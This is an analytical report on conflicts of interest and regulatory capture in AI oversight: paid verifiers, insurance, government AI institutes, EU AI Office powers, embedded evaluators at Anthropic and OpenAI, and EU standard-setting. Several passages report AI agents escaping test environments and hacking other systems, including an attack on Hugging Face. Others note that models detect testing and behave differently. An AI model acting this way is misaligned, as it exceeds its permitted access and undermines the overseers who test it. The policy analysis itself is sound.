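The Institute for Law and AI argues that this arrangement gives verifiers a financial reason to accept low safety standards. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't remove the problem. If a developer pays a verifier $5 million a year, the verifier gets that fee whether this year's report is good or bad, but it may lose the contract for the next five years if the report is bad. Many assessors are also small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess.

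An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports the objection. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected about half of a group of factories and instead assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

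The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that building AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains notoriously difficult. But removing verifiers' reasons to be dishonest matters even more if a second test can't easily expose dishonesty. A government could copy the payment system by collecting a levy from developers and assigning verifiers itself.

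### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, but an insurer that overlooked a danger, whether by mistake or to win business, would have to pay for the resulting harm.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point to the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped spread fire prevention. Trout and Dattani work for a company that insures AI risks, so they have a financial interest in the idea. Their example is still a good one for harms that happen often, because insurers could learn from each fire which houses were dangerous. Insurers can't learn about AI catastrophes that way, and they would not bear all the losses from one.

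Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage, and the developer's policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million. The insurer would have reason to spend far less on preventing the disaster than it would cost everyone else. Raising the limit would help only if insurers had the capital to cover the larger payout.

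CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, however, describes many insurers excluding AI from their policies and lacking the loss data they need to set prices. It recommends creating a federal incident database and preparing a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers. A backstop might persuade insurers to return, but it would also give them less reason to be careful about the worst cases. CSIS also wants governments to license independent verifiers, which suggests that insurance and verification could work together. For instance, an insurer with money at stake could commission the verifier's report, rather than leaving the developer to commission it.

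### How supporters of AI auditing reply

Supporters of private AI auditing acknowledge the conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also recommends a waiting period for people moving between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction. KPMG's case is a good argument for that rule. The paper calls for urgent exploration of payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

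Their main institutional proposal is a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The PCAOB's history suggests that such a body could improve audits even if developers kept paying for them. But it would also need its own inspectors and money, because the threat of revocation would not by itself reveal poor work.

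Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for ordinary harms to people and property. It admits that a competitive market fits voluntary verification more naturally, which is a significant concession because competition is central to Hadfield's proposal. In praising the FRONTIER Act, Fathom stresses that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate in practice, but that may be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

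Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. The first, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier developers, is the best that anyone achieves today. The second, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, would give auditors more access and make them rely less on what the company tells them. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Even a truly independent auditor could therefore approve a developer that was hiding something important.

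### Who would write the audit standards

Illinois will need auditing standards by 2028, and any standards written now may soon be obsolete. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which changed its underlying model and gained the ability to work with images within a year. Developers who tested an earlier model did not foresee that people would soon connect several copies of it to carry out multi-step projects. The paper therefore proposes a permanent board to keep revising the standards, and audits that cover a company's safety culture and development process as well as its finished models.

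Plans for private AI auditors call for developers, auditors, governments and the public all to take part in setting audit standards, but leave open who would have the deciding votes. AI companies have much of the expertise, but if they controlled the standard, it could make a weak audit look rigorous. Congress faced the same choice in 2002, when the accountants' professional association, the AICPA, wrote the standards for auditing public companies. Congress gave that job to the PCAOB, which also inspects the auditors. Accountants have two of its five votes.

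## AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office

Governments also employ their own AI testers, whose pay doesn't depend on pleasing a developer. The AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States test advanced models but cannot punish the companies that build them. The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can evaluate models and also enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

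Developers hold no board seats at any of the three bodies. If these bodies turn out to be lenient, the cause must be whom they hire, what developers let them see, or what politicians want from them.

### Who leads them and who works there

Politicians or senior officials choose the leaders of all three. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would be its new director. The AI Office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official.

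Unlike North Carolina's dentists, the AI industry cannot elect its overseers, but a new government can quickly change an institute's purpose. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The Department of Commerce said the American institute, now called CAISI, would be the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing. CAISI is not a regulator.

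Many of the technical staff come from developers. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its safety work in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves don't show that anyone treated a company leniently. The institutes could hardly do their work without such people, but they face the same risk the accounting board faced with KPMG, that staff will want jobs at the companies they examine.

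The United States, Britain and the European Commission have different rules for officials who change jobs. American federal employees cannot work on matters that affect their own finances, and usually have to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year. After they leave, they can never represent a company before the government in a specific case they handled, but they can join that company the next day. Senior British civil servants may need permission for a new job for up to two years after leaving, and the government can make them wait. European Commission staff also need permission for two years, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with their recent work. The European rule is probably the strictest of the three, if officials are willing to refuse permission.

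| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the head | British government | Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Main limit on moving to a developer | Some staff need permission for up to two years | Staff cannot represent the company in cases they handled | Staff need permission for two years |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By legal right |
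| Sanctions | None | None | Restrictions, recalls and fines, through the Commission |

### Access by agreement

When the British and American governments set up their AI safety institutes, neither gave its institute a legal right to demand models for testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the American institute test their models before and after release. These agreements gave the institute access it could not otherwise have had, but a company can leave a voluntary agreement or hand over a model too late for much testing.

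The institutes also need developers' cooperation to publish much of what they find. They jointly published results for a version of Anthropic's Claude in November 2024. CAISI has been freer to criticise DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and in September 2025 it reported serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. The public learns more about the company that has no agreement with the tester. One explanation is that DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI did not need permission to test them. This is simpler than the explanation a sceptic might offer, that CAISI is like a licensing board that pursues outsiders and spares its own members.

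*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability in which an overseer must be able to observe what someone does, require them to justify it and impose consequences if the justification is poor. The two institutes can observe what a developer does if the developer consents. They can ask for a justification but not compel one, and they cannot impose consequences.

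Of the arrangements Rost rated, US regulation of medical devices that use AI scored highest on accountability. The Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, keeps a public database of reported harms and can withdraw its authorisation. The ratings are one person's judgement. Most of these devices also do one narrow task, which makes them much easier to assess than a frontier model. A legal right of access does not solve another problem Rost points out, which is that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently.

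### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has several powers, which it would normally use in the following order.

1. *Asking for information.* The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents about a model.
2. *Evaluating the model.* If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can demand access to the model itself, including its source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
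3. *Restricting the model.* It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
4. *Fining the developer.* A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is itself grounds for a fine.

A developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it, whereas American state courts cannot make a medical board's sanction harsher. But a developer will not appeal if the Commission closes the case against it, and the AI Act creates no equivalent of Britain's Professional Standards Authority, which can appeal lenient decisions.

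The Commission may also lack the staff to use these powers well. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that governments struggle to provide the costly technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They add that the Act splits enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, which could slow the response when an agent built on one company's model causes problems in another company's product.

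#### The scientific panel

A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office. The Act requires panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. No American medical board has a comparable rule, since most reserve a majority of seats for the people they regulate.

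The panel is therefore a way to get expertise without giving practitioners a vote. The rule cannot remove every tie to developers, because university researchers may depend on them for grants, computing power or their students' future jobs. Publishing panel members' interests at least lets outsiders see some of those ties.

If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission may then evaluate the model, but doesn't have to. The panel has no vote on the outcome, whereas a public member of a medical board votes on a doctor's case. But the panel can send an alert without waiting for a complaint, and a commissioner who ignored a written warning from independent scientists would have to answer for it if the model later caused harm.

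#### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The first big test of these powers may come from incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed themselves. Both said their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that by mid-October the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

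Some lawyers think the incidents fall outside the AI Act, which does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether that includes an agent that gets into the real world by accident. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could have strong powers over a finished model but none over the period when these incidents happened.

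Institutes that test finished models have the same blind spot. In one of the incidents, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught this by examining the final version, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks come from models that a developer uses internally, and that safety depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. The paper comes from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour and would benefit from more embedded evaluation, but the argument is sound.

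### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. The team's six members have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto its reports. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend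 on it financially.

METR used to work under tighter terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several developers, and each decided what non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic could block or edit any part of a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

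For the next report, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

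Anthropic removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it had a veto, but it removed a great deal from the later report. The later team had seen internal data and interviewed staff, while Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from the company's risk report. There was therefore much more to redact, so the difference doesn't mean Anthropic had become more secretive. Deeper access gave METR a better basis for its conclusions, but the redactions made them harder for readers to check.

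METR's evaluators publicly disagreed with their host, Anthropic. Their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says that the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had no power to act on this disagreement beyond publishing it.

#### The terms at OpenAI

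OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Evaluator and company | Length of work | What the company can have removed | Other terms |
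|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (November report) | Over eleven weeks | Any non-public information | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Apollo cannot freely publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

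OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows the company to ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before the company has fixed it. A delay is harder to justify if it keeps a warning from the public until after a model's release.

If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo Research that a safety test was badly done, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. The rule protects OpenAI from stray remarks that may be wrong, but it also gives the company some control over when insiders' concerns become public. Georgia's medical board often learned nothing about a bad doctor until someone at a hospital spoke up. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats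 the right to describe such limits as essential.

Employees may also find it hard to talk to the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

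Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the people who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. The most serious limit is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. The full findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is meant to be independent of the company's managers, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

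Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. The company studies the inner workings of models, and the main audience for its work with OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not qualify as outside oversight.

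#### Whether a guest can be a check

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and can be stripped by Anthropic of any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

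Gyges was writing in September, before METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its warning threshold. That disagreement suggests that friendship has not made the evaluators docile. The worry about sympathy still has some basis, because Loyd gave Lapaglia back his licence after meeting him for one hearing, and METR's staff may spend months beside the people whose work they judge.

The objection about staffing is stronger. Anthropic's research changes weekly, and the team that studied it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. That is about half a year of one person's work.

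The objection about authority is the strongest. A bank supervisor works for the state, so she can stay even if the bank would like her to leave. METR works at Anthropic as a guest. Losing access would end the work, so evaluators have a reason to be careful with their hosts even if the hosts never threaten them. Refusing payment, as METR and Transluce do, removes financial dependence but not dependence on access.

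### State fines and the federal bills

Two American states have enacted penalties for frontier developers that break their rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

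These are small sums for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. State fines can add up over several violations, and a company could lose customers if officials found that it had lied about its safety work. But neither law works like a licence, since the state cannot stop a developer from releasing models merely because it has been fined before.

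Members of Congress proposed three bills in late 2026 that would go further. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would not override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version relied on licensed private verifiers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures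 would take 18 months to begin.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to professional licensing, because a developer would need permission before it could act. The government would not have to prove harm after the fact, which medical boards find slow and expensive. But established companies can afford a long approval process and small ones often can't, so the largest developers might come to favor the rule, much as established professionals gain from strict entry requirements. Requiring approval only for models above a high threshold would reduce this risk.

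The SAFE AI Act would address the strongest objection to METR's position, because a developer could not dismiss a government evaluator for writing an unwelcome report. The evaluator would still need to understand the technology, and would probably have worked at a developer or hope to work at one.

All three bills would place the regulator under the commerce secretary, which would leave it as exposed to a change of administration as the accounting board is.

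### Research on capture in AI policy

Researchers have so far studied capture in AI policy mostly by asking people about it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

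The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. In teeth whitening, by contrast, the captured board eagerly enforced its rules against competitors. AI developers have less to gain from strict rules than dentists did, unless the rules fall mainly on smaller rivals.

The study interviewed only seventeen people, who discussed only the United States, and its figures show how many of them mentioned each channel of capture, not how much it changed any decision. The interviews also predate the AI Office's enforcement powers, the state laws and the embedded evaluators. They are a good guide to where to look for capture, but they cannot show how much of it there is.

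In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that companies try to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can interpret. They counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did.

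This is some evidence against the idea that companies flood officials with information through public comments, but, as Tran and colleagues recognise, it is only limited evidence about capture as a whole. A company with valuable private data may not bother to cite papers, and can make its case in a meeting. The number of citations also doesn't show whom officials listened to. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on other industries, which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

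*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI regulation may be especially prone to capture. The technology changes quickly, the companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few of them control most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it. Like Kennedy's reasoning about the dentists, the argument doesn't depend on anyone being corrupt. But it assumes that the companies are almost the only source of expertise, and the government institutes exist partly to change that.

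### Which of them resembles a licensing board

In its formal structure, the AI Office is the least like a board run by practitioners. It has no seats for developers, its scientific panel excludes them, and it can demand information without waiting for a complaint. But it has hardly used its powers yet, so nobody can say whether it will be strict. The accounting board also had strong powers and few accountants, yet punished only a small share of the bad audits it found. Developers have more influence over the detailed rules and technical standards that companies follow than over the AI Office itself.

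The British and American institutes are closer to the accountants' old Public Oversight Board, which could not punish anyone. They could not have fined a developer or delayed a release even if every tester had come from a university, so critics who worry about former OpenAI staff at the institutes may be focusing on the wrong problem. Changing the members of a medical board can change who keeps a licence, but the institutes make no such decisions.

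Staff backgrounds can still affect what an institute tests and how bluntly it reports the results. A tester who sympathises with her former colleagues might describe a failure as a minor limitation. Publishing is most of what these institutes can do, so rules on conflicts of interest would help most if they covered the choice of tests and the writing of reports.

Embedded evaluators, like licensing boards, rely on the people they assess for almost everything they learn, which is an important weakness. In some ways they are worse placed, because a medical board can subpoena records from an unwilling doctor, while Transluce must ask OpenAI for the information it needs.

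### The case for testing without punishment

Many people who want strong oversight would still keep testing separate from the power to punish. A developer that fears a fine will have its lawyers control what testers see, and it may hand over only what the law requires and argue about every definition. If it trusts the testers, it may show them an unreleased model, admit that a safeguard isn't working and ask for help. The British and American institutes obtained early access to models although no law required developers to grant it, and they probably could not have done so if they had the power to punish.

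Aviation offers a good precedent. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, so the FAA hears about dangers it might otherwise discover only after a crash. In medicine, by contrast, many British doctors became afraid to write honestly about their errors after the Bawa-Garba case.

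Tests of AI models are also immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing and verifying AI companies puts "the cart before the horse". There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned in training to do well on the tests. Fining a company over a test that might measure the wrong thing would be unfair, and it might encourage developers to train their models to pass the test instead of making them safer. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and better methods can emerge.

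These are strong reasons not to punish a company for a bad test result, but much weaker reasons to have nobody who can punish it for anything. Under the aviation scheme, NASA collects the reports, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, imposes penalties and can ground an airline. The scheme does not protect pilots who commit crimes. Judging whether a developer concealed an incident, lied about its safeguards or refused to let an evaluator in does not require a mature science of AI risk.

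The AI Office can both test a model and fine its developer, two jobs that aviation separates. A company may therefore be less open with the Office than with the British institute. The Commission could reduce this problem by promising lighter treatment to developers that promptly report their own failures. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves disclosed the incidents behind the Commission's current inquiries, so a heavy fine could discourage the next company from coming forward, while doing nothing could suggest that disclosure is enough to escape the consequences.

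## The European committee that writes AI standards

A regulator can punish a company only for breaking a rule, and in the European Union private standards bodies write much of the detail in the rules for AI. The AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are turning these requirements into technical standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

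### From a draft to a legal presumption

A standard goes through five steps before it has legal force.

1. *Request.* The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular subjects. It first did so for AI in May 2023, and revised the request in 2025 after the Act had passed.
2. *Drafting.* Working groups of experts write a text and try to reach consensus on it.
3. *Enquiry and vote.* Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body. The national bodies then vote.
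4. *Review.* The Commission checks whether the standard does what the Act requires, and can refuse it.
5. *Publication.* The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

If a company follows the published standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities can still challenge the company, but they have to overcome the presumption first. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way, though few are likely to take on the extra work and uncertainty. For most high-risk systems, companies assess their own compliance, so often nobody outside the company will check a system before it goes on sale. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that standards of this kind form part of EU law.

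### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct restricts members from revealing who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people involved in JTC 21 and found 143 (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

| Whom they represent | People found | Share |
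|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society organisations | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. Their share of the whole committee is less certain, because the Commission said that more than 200 experts were registered. If there were exactly 200, the 57 people missing from the sample could put the industry share anywhere from 39% to 68%. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think its sample was biased, but consultants who sell advice on AI rules have a reason to advertise their membership, so the sample may overrepresent them.

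The European Commission has given two different answers about whether industry holds a majority on the committee. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that it did and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a March 2025 survey of the committee showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

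Both counts could be right if many of the independents were consultants. Without the consultancies, the industry share in the campaigners' own figures falls from 55% to 38%. Consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them, so outsiders can't tell whether "independent" or "industry" describes them better. The survey results are on a platform the public cannot access, and the Commission did not say how many people answered.

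The count is weaker evidence for the claim that the largest technology companies dominate the committee. American companies supplied nearly a quarter of the 54 corporate members, or about 13 people, and China's Huawei supplied four. Together they made up roughly 12% of everyone found. More than half of the corporate members came from European companies, most of which sent one person each. But some consultants may have been working for the largest companies, and a few well-prepared people can have disproportionate influence.

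### Who votes and who has time to write

National standards bodies vote on the finished standard, not the experts in the working groups. Each body votes after its own "mirror committee" has agreed on a position. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees, usually for a fee that is small for a multinational. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had heard people from seven countries voice similar opinions, then realised that these people all had the same line manager. A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described much the same thing on the record.

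The few national committees that publish their membership lean further towards industry. Companies held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society had 4% of the places on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one (Britain still belongs to CEN and CENELEC despite leaving the EU). Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's position, but they could influence that position before it was agreed.

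EU law gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions one recognised organisation each. These four organisations can join the working groups, propose text and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote. They can also hold important posts. Small Business Standards runs the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on making the committee more inclusive. Other organisations, such as the children's rights group 5Rights, also take part. A non-profit can also join a national delegation and help decide how that country votes.

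Participation takes a lot of time. The Commission gives the trade unions' organisation an average of €366,000 a year and the consumers' organisation €1.37 million, but the money has to cover their work on all standards, not just those for AI. An expert from another non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), which drew on interviews, had already identified the time commitment, the complexity of the process and industry dominance as barriers.

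Small companies have similar problems. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) describe unequal influence on the committees and warn that the cost of following the standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of Germany's AI industry association, so this complaint comes from within the industry. Large companies may gain from a demanding standard if it resembles what they already do, much as dentists gained from a broad reading of their licensing law.

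### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest evidence of what companies wanted comes from a dispute about quality management, meaning how a company organises, checks and documents its work. According to an anonymous expert who worked on both the European and international standards, large American technology companies pushed the European committee, JTC 21, to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject.

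Companies had a legitimate reason to want one standard, which would let them use the same procedures everywhere. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. If hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants, a company using the ISO/IEC definition of risk could weigh the harm to them against its own profit.

The Commission reviewed the international standard and ruled it unsuitable. JTC 21 then went through it line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and writing a new European standard, EN 18286. ANEC, the consumers' organisation, contributed from the beginning and expects the result to give consumers stronger safeguards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). So the companies had enough influence to get their preferred text considered, but could not get it through the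 Commission's review. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

### Late standards and new deadlines

The Commission had wanted all the standards in 2025. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that none was finished by the committee's Copenhagen meeting that November. The drafts on data and bias were still in progress, and the cybersecurity draft needed a comprehensive rewrite because the Commission had found it inadequate. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Some people involved had told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies might be slowing the work deliberately because they preferred international standards. Nobody has shown that companies did this, and the shortage of experts is enough to explain much of the delay.

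In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to save time by allowing a draft to be published directly after a favourable vote at the enquiry stage, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Skipping the final vote removes a chance to reject a text that changed after the enquiry.

Legislators then gave companies more time by amending the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late standards as one reason for the change. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products such as medical devices. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. Companies would have struggled to comply with requirements that nobody had yet explained in detail. But the change also means that a slow committee can postpone legal protection for everyone,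 intentionally or not.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 the same month. The Commission published the reference to the standard in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and EN 18286 became the first AI standard to carry the presumption of conformity. It applies to providers of AI systems in every sector.

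### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, including frontier developers, can instead use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act until standards for those models exist. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, but it gives the AI Office a detailed description of what a developer has promised.

Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part in the drafting. Independent chairs led it, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In JTC 21, by contrast, an employee of a company that will have to follow a standard can edit it.

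Developers still had better access to the chairs than anyone else, because they attended dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants did not. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model providers, mostly large American companies, would do most of the work. The chairs needed to learn from developers which safety measures were feasible, but no independent researcher was in the workshops to disagree if a company claimed that a test was impractical.

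The complaint dates from January 2025, and the chairs' final version of the code was published that July. That version does not look like a text that companies wrote for themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it demands extensive measures on cybersecurity and on preventing misuse, which the Act itself gives relatively little attention. They also warn that leaving providers a lot of discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents.

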